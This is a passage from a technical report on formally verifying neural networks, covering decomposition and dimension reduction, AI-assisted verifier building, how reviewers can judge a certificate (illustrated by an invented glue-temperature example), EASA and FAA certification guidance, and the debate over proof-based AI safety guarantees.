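| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

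Training for a larger permitted change left fewer claims undecided but made the networks much less accurate. At 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but this may only reflect the verifier's limits. The wide network's true score could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the standard network's anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%. The 2,994 undecided images alone took about 35 days of computing time.

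A loss of accuracy this large would make most scientific surrogates useless. The loss may be smaller when the property is one that a good answer should have anyway, such as meeting the constraints of a power grid.

### Splitting a network into parts

If one half of a network feeds the other, a verifier can treat them separately. It proves that the first half always produces values in some set S, then that the second half has the required property for every value in S. If each half has 20 unstable neurons, the verifier may have to check up to 2⁴⁰ cases (about a trillion) for the whole network at once, but only up to about two million in total for the two halves separately.

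The difficulty lies in finding S. In the two-input network from earlier sections, the first half computes z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁, and the second half computes y = ReLU(z₁) + 2·ReLU(z₂). If S records only that z₁ lies between 0 and 3 and z₂ between −1 and 1, the best bound on y is 5. One more fact about the first half is enough to get the true maximum of 3:

z₁ + 2z₂ = 3x₂ ≤ 3.

If z₂ is positive, then y = z₁ + 2z₂, which is at most 3. Otherwise y = z₁, which is also at most 3.

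Nobody has a general method for finding such facts in a large network, because the values in its hidden layers usually have no clear meaning. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), proving properties of a network directly in a proof assistant is infeasible, partly because networks are massive and partly because they have no meaningful subcomponents.

The method is more promising where the values between the parts have a meaning. A network that advances a simulation step by step produces a physical state after each step. If the verifier proves that every permitted state leads to another permitted state, as in the controller benchmark cersyve, the result covers any number of steps. Such a proof can show that a simulated concentration never becomes negative, but not that the simulation stays accurate.

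### Using fewer inputs

Sometimes a few numbers determine all of a network's inputs. One benchmark concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its designers placed an image-generating network in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers for variations in the scene. Nine verifiers solved all 60 claims in 2026. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

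In scientific work, this reduction in dimension can be exact. Suppose a surrogate takes a map of heat sources with 10,000 points, but three machine settings determine the whole map. If the formula that turns the settings into the map becomes the first layer of the network, the verifier needs to search only three dimensions and still covers every map the machine can produce.

### Software and proofs written by AI

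Vibecheck, a new verifier, came second in 2026 on both the regular and the extended benchmarks. Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, and Doug Wehbe created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck solved 3,108 regular claims, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers. It combines most of the methods first used in earlier verifiers.

An AI agent can thus help two people build a leading verifier quickly, but Vibecheck has no proof of correctness. A proof would take 20 months at the tenfold effort that Tobler and colleagues cited.

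AI systems may reduce that ratio, because a proof assistant rejects their mistakes. Language models wrote the 30 graphics-card programs that Lean checked in Browne and colleagues' tests. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a larger project, to verify the messaging app Signal with the help of AI tools.

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. *New open tool*, a newsletter by developers of verified software, assumes that AI can prove its own code correct and focuses on whether the proved guarantee is the intended one. Their program, claimcheck, has a language model translate formal statements back into English without seeing the original requirement, then compares the translation with the requirement. This kind of check might catch the mistake from an earlier section in which a query joined the possible violations with "and" instead of "or".

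AI could most easily reduce the work done only once, such as proving rules for missing operations or proving a fast checker correct. The search for a proof still has to be repeated for each network. AI could help there too by suggesting facts like z₁ + 2z₂ ≤ 3, since a verifier can test each suggestion and a wrong one only wastes time. Even so, some certificates would probably remain very long.

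## Judging how much assurance a certificate gives

The phrase "formally verified" can describe a proved bound on a solution's error over a whole domain, or a proof that changing one pixel of one photograph leaves its label the same. To judge how much assurance a claim gives, a reviewer should ask what the supplier proved, over which inputs, about which file, in which arithmetic, with which checker and under which assumptions.

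### What to ask for

The property should be an inequality with numbers and units. The evidence for it is the query that the verifier read and a plain-language translation by someone who did not write the query. The reviewer should also ask for the results of every query the supplier tried, because a supplier who attempted 100 claims and proved 60 could show only the 60.

For each input, the reviewer needs the range the proof covers alongside the range that occurs in operation. Separate ranges can describe real conditions poorly. An airliner flies fast at high altitude and slowly near the ground, but ranges that span its extreme speeds and altitudes also include slow flight at high altitude, where it would stall. Cong Liu of Collins Aerospace proposes using a convex hull instead, the smallest region without dents that contains a given set of points, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial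 Neural Networks in Aerospace*. Leading verifiers can already handle such regions because linear inequalities describe them.

In its 2024 *Concept Paper* on machine learning, EASA asks for a monitor that checks, while the network runs, whether the range and distribution of its inputs match the declared operating conditions. The range check is enough for a certificate, which holds for every input in the certified region however often that input occurs. Test results also need the distribution check, because the average error may change if rare inputs become common.

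The file matters because a verifier usually reads an ONNX translation of the trained network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence and refers readers to other software, such as PyTorch, for some details. A digital fingerprint can show that the verified and deployed files are identical, but not that two programs interpret the file the same way. To check this, the reviewer can ask for a comparison of the programs' outputs on many inputs, or for a proof that the outputs never differ by more than a stated amount.

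A proof may also leave out the conversions between physical quantities and the numbers the network uses, a problem that Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. The reviewer should find out whether the proof covers those conversions or only the network itself.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic needs either a proved allowance for rounding or a margin far larger than any rounding error seen in tests. EASA lets developers change the number format or use Winograd convolution after training if the outputs stay within a stated tolerance. Winograd convolution produced the most false certificates in Jia and Rinard's attacks. If the permitted tolerance is larger than the certificate's margin, a developer could follow EASA's guidance and still lose the guarantee.

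Next, the reviewer needs to know what accepted the proof. A verifier's own report of success gives the least assurance. A certificate checked by a separate program is better, and one accepted by a checker that has itself been proved correct is better still. The reviewer should be able to rerun the checker on the supplied files. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools. A tool may not need formal approval, known as qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. By the same logic, a verifier that writes certificates could go without qualification if the checker is qualified.

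Assumptions are the easiest part to overlook, because a proof assistant accepts a theorem whether or not its assumptions are true. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, but that list does not include conditions written into the theorem, such as "if these bounds hold". Shavit and colleagues' theorem about water waves, for example, assumes interval bounds that came from outside Lean. Someone has to read the theorem's statement and find separate evidence for each condition.

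### A hypothetical case: choosing a glue

Suppose that a layer of glue at mid-depth joins the two halves of a ceramic plate 20 millimetres thick. An electric current heats the plate evenly and coolant keeps both faces at 20 °C, so the plate is hottest at the glue. Engineers want to set the temperature that the glue must withstand, and they use a PINN that predicts the temperature at each depth and time. The plate, the network and the numbers below are invented.

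The temperature u follows the heat equation

u_t = κ·u_xx + s.

Here κ, which measures how quickly heat spreads, is 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, and s, the rate at which the plate would warm if no heat escaped, is 1.6 °C per second. For a thickness L, the middle eventually settles at

s·L²/(8κ) = 1.6 × 50 = 80 °C

above the temperature of the faces, which is 100 °C. The network's highest prediction is also 100 °C. (For a plate this simple, nobody would need a network, but the formula makes the example easy to check.)

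Multiplying a bound on the residual by the same factor of 50 seconds gives a bound on the error it causes. A residual that is never more than 0.008 °C per second acts like a small heat source and can change the temperature by at most 0.4 °C. If the network is also wrong by at most 0.1 °C at the faces and at the starting time, the solution error is at most 0.5 °C.

| Link | Status | Evidence | Allowance |
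|---|---|---|---|
| The query states the right property in the right units | Assumed | A second engineer read it | None |
| The verified file matches the trained network | Tested | Outputs agree at 10,000 inputs | None |
| The residual and boundary errors stay within their limits | Proved | A checker recomputed the bounds over the whole domain | Included in the next row |
| A small residual implies a small solution error | Proved | The argument above | 0.5 °C |
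| The checker's own arithmetic is accurate enough | Assumed | It uses 64-bit floats with no proof about rounding | None |
| The running program rounds accurately enough | Tested | 32-bit and 64-bit runs differ by at most 0.0001 °C | 0.0001 °C |
| The plate conducts heat as well as the model assumes | Tested | Measured to within 10% | 8.9 °C |
| The faces stay at 20 °C | Tested | Measured to within 2 °C | 2.0 °C |
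| The heat equation describes this plate | Assumed | Engineering judgement | Unknown |

The largest allowance comes from the conductivity. The temperature rise is inversely proportional to it, so if the true value is 10% lower than the model assumes, the rise is 80/0.9, or 88.9 °C, instead of 80 °C. Adding all the allowances to the prediction gives 111.4 °C. An engineer who looked only at the certificate would conclude that the glue never gets hotter than 100.5 °C and might choose a glue rated for 105 °C.

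Making the residual and boundary errors ten times smaller could take much more computing and would lower the total only to 110.9 °C, whereas measuring the conductivity to within 5% would lower it to 106.7 °C. Once the solution error is half a degree, money is better spent on laboratory measurements than on improving the verifier.

Adding the allowances assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. If the two measurement errors are independent, an engineer might combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 9.1 °C instead of 10.9 °C. The 0.5 °C should still be added in full, because it is a limit on a fixed error whose value within that limit is unknown.

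The last row of the table could matter more than all the others. The model assumes perfect contact between the plate and the cooled surfaces. If the conductivity is 2 watts per metre per degree, 32,000 watts per square metre must flow through each face. A layer of air a hundredth of a millimetre thick on each side would then make the plate about 12 °C hotter, roughly as much as all the allowances together. The certificate would still be valid, because it assumes there is no gap.

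### What aviation regulators ask for

In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in the ForMuLA project, whose bearing-life estimator was described earlier. EASA concluded that formal methods could help assess whether a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, but that the tools needed further development before they could handle large models. The estimator only informed ground maintenance, so the project did not test whether a regulator would accept a proof for a network that affects a flight.

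The 2024 *Concept Paper* turned this into guidance. EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but "limited to local evaluations", meaning proofs about small regions around particular inputs. This still fairly describes work on image classifiers, but it is too pessimistic for networks with few inputs. Verifiers have bounded the residuals of several PINNs over their whole domains and proved safety properties over a controller's entire state space.

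EASA uses stronger language about the step after training, when developers convert the network to another format, optimise it and build the version that runs on the aircraft. Developers must show that this has not damaged the network's required properties, and EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. Elsewhere, it also mentions getting the same results on the same test data as a possible approach. EASA thus sees a particular need for proof at a step that most network certificates leave out.

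EASA says that its existing guidance does not cover the peculiarities of graphics cards, such as timing that can vary from run to run, and that graphics cards will need their own guidance. When a developer moves an approved network to a new platform, most of the evidence about training carries over, but the developer must address all the implementation objectives again. Similarly, a certificate's proof in exact arithmetic still holds on the new platform, but its allowance for rounding may not.

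For surrogates, EASA adds two objectives. The developer has to document the accuracy of the model that the surrogate imitates, and to identify and reduce the extra uncertainty from using a surrogate, which EASA calls "another step away from reality". The first objective is important because EASA allows a surrogate's test data to come entirely from the original simulation. Without this objective, a surrogate could pass every test even if nobody had compared it or the simulation with a measurement. For the plate, the objective would require evidence about the conductivity and the contact with the coolant.

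None of this is final. EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026 it released a draft of the next *Concept Paper*, which, according to EASA's announcement, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. A developer who wants to rely on a certificate therefore has to agree with the regulator on its value case by case.

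The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing it together. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026. The EUROCAE working group responsible, WG-114, still lists it as a draft on its page, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases is due in mid-2027.

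Even once published, the standard will not cover the most critical functions. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that the first version covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also intends to exclude levels A and B at first.

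### A network approved on tests

The United States has started from individual applications instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, describe an early example. Collins makes a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, and the company replaced the function's slow algorithm with a small neural network. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Collins agreed on how the company could show that the network meets the regulations, and the FAA approved a document recording the method. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot.

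Collins described the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, and supplied test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a formal proof. The case shows that a regulator can accept a low-risk network without one. At least in aviation, there still seems to be no public example of an approval in which a certificate was the deciding factor.

A proof might have been feasible for a network of this kind. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins presents a method for networks that approximate a function of a few inputs with known limits. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than an average over test flights, but the method works only if the original function is explicit enough to bound throughout each region.

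Conventional software tests are less informative for neural networks than for other programs. Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because code that never runs may hide a fault. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can exercise every neuron in a network, so full coverage gives almost no assurance. A proof over a region does not have this weakness.

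The FAA's priorities may favour certificates in the long run. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency objects that the draft standard focuses more on how developers build a network than on the finished network. It wants evidence about several measurable characteristics, including how much the output changes when an input changes. A robustness certificate provides direct evidence of this. Another characteristic, the expected error in use, is statistical, so it needs representative data, which no proof about the weights can replace.

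Research for the FAA suggests how the two kinds of evidence could be combined. Paul, Prince and colleagues developed a way to argue from explicit premises that a machine-learning system is safe. Their example is a system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. In such an argument, a certificate could support one premise, such as "the network's output stays within these limits", and tests or measurements could support the others. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also covers run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the system during operation and a simpler backup can take over. The monitor and backup are usually much smaller than the network, so they are easier to verify.

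### The dispute over proof-based guarantees

Researchers also debate whether proofs could make AI systems in general safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argued that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees of safety. Their proposal combines a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable and a verifier that supplies a proof that the system meets the specification. The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its director.

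The guarantee in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal is explicitly relative to the world model, not the real world directly, and they handle uncertainty by including it in the model. For the plate, this would mean proving that the glue stays below 112 °C for every conductivity within 10% of the measured value and every face temperature between 18 and 22 °C. This theorem would be far more useful than one about a single ideal plate, and because it adds only two inputs, current verifiers might be able to prove it.

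Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about the physical world are not available, because models of physical systems are approximations and nobody can measure the state of the world completely enough to know that a proof's starting conditions hold. He accepts that formal verification works for software and other systems that symbols can describe exactly, but he objects to extending the word "proof" from the program to its effects.

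Advocates and critics both accept that a theorem is only as good as its model, but they differ over how often a model can be good enough. For heat flow in a solid plate, the equation is very well tested, and the main uncertainties are a few numbers that a laboratory can measure. The advocates' approach works well there, although it would still miss the air gap unless someone had included it in the model. For an AI system that talks to people or acts on the open internet, nobody has a comparable equation, and the critics' case is much stronger. In either setting, measurements during operation can reveal that the model no longer applies. For example, a temperature sensor next to the glue would detect the air gap even if the model omitted it.
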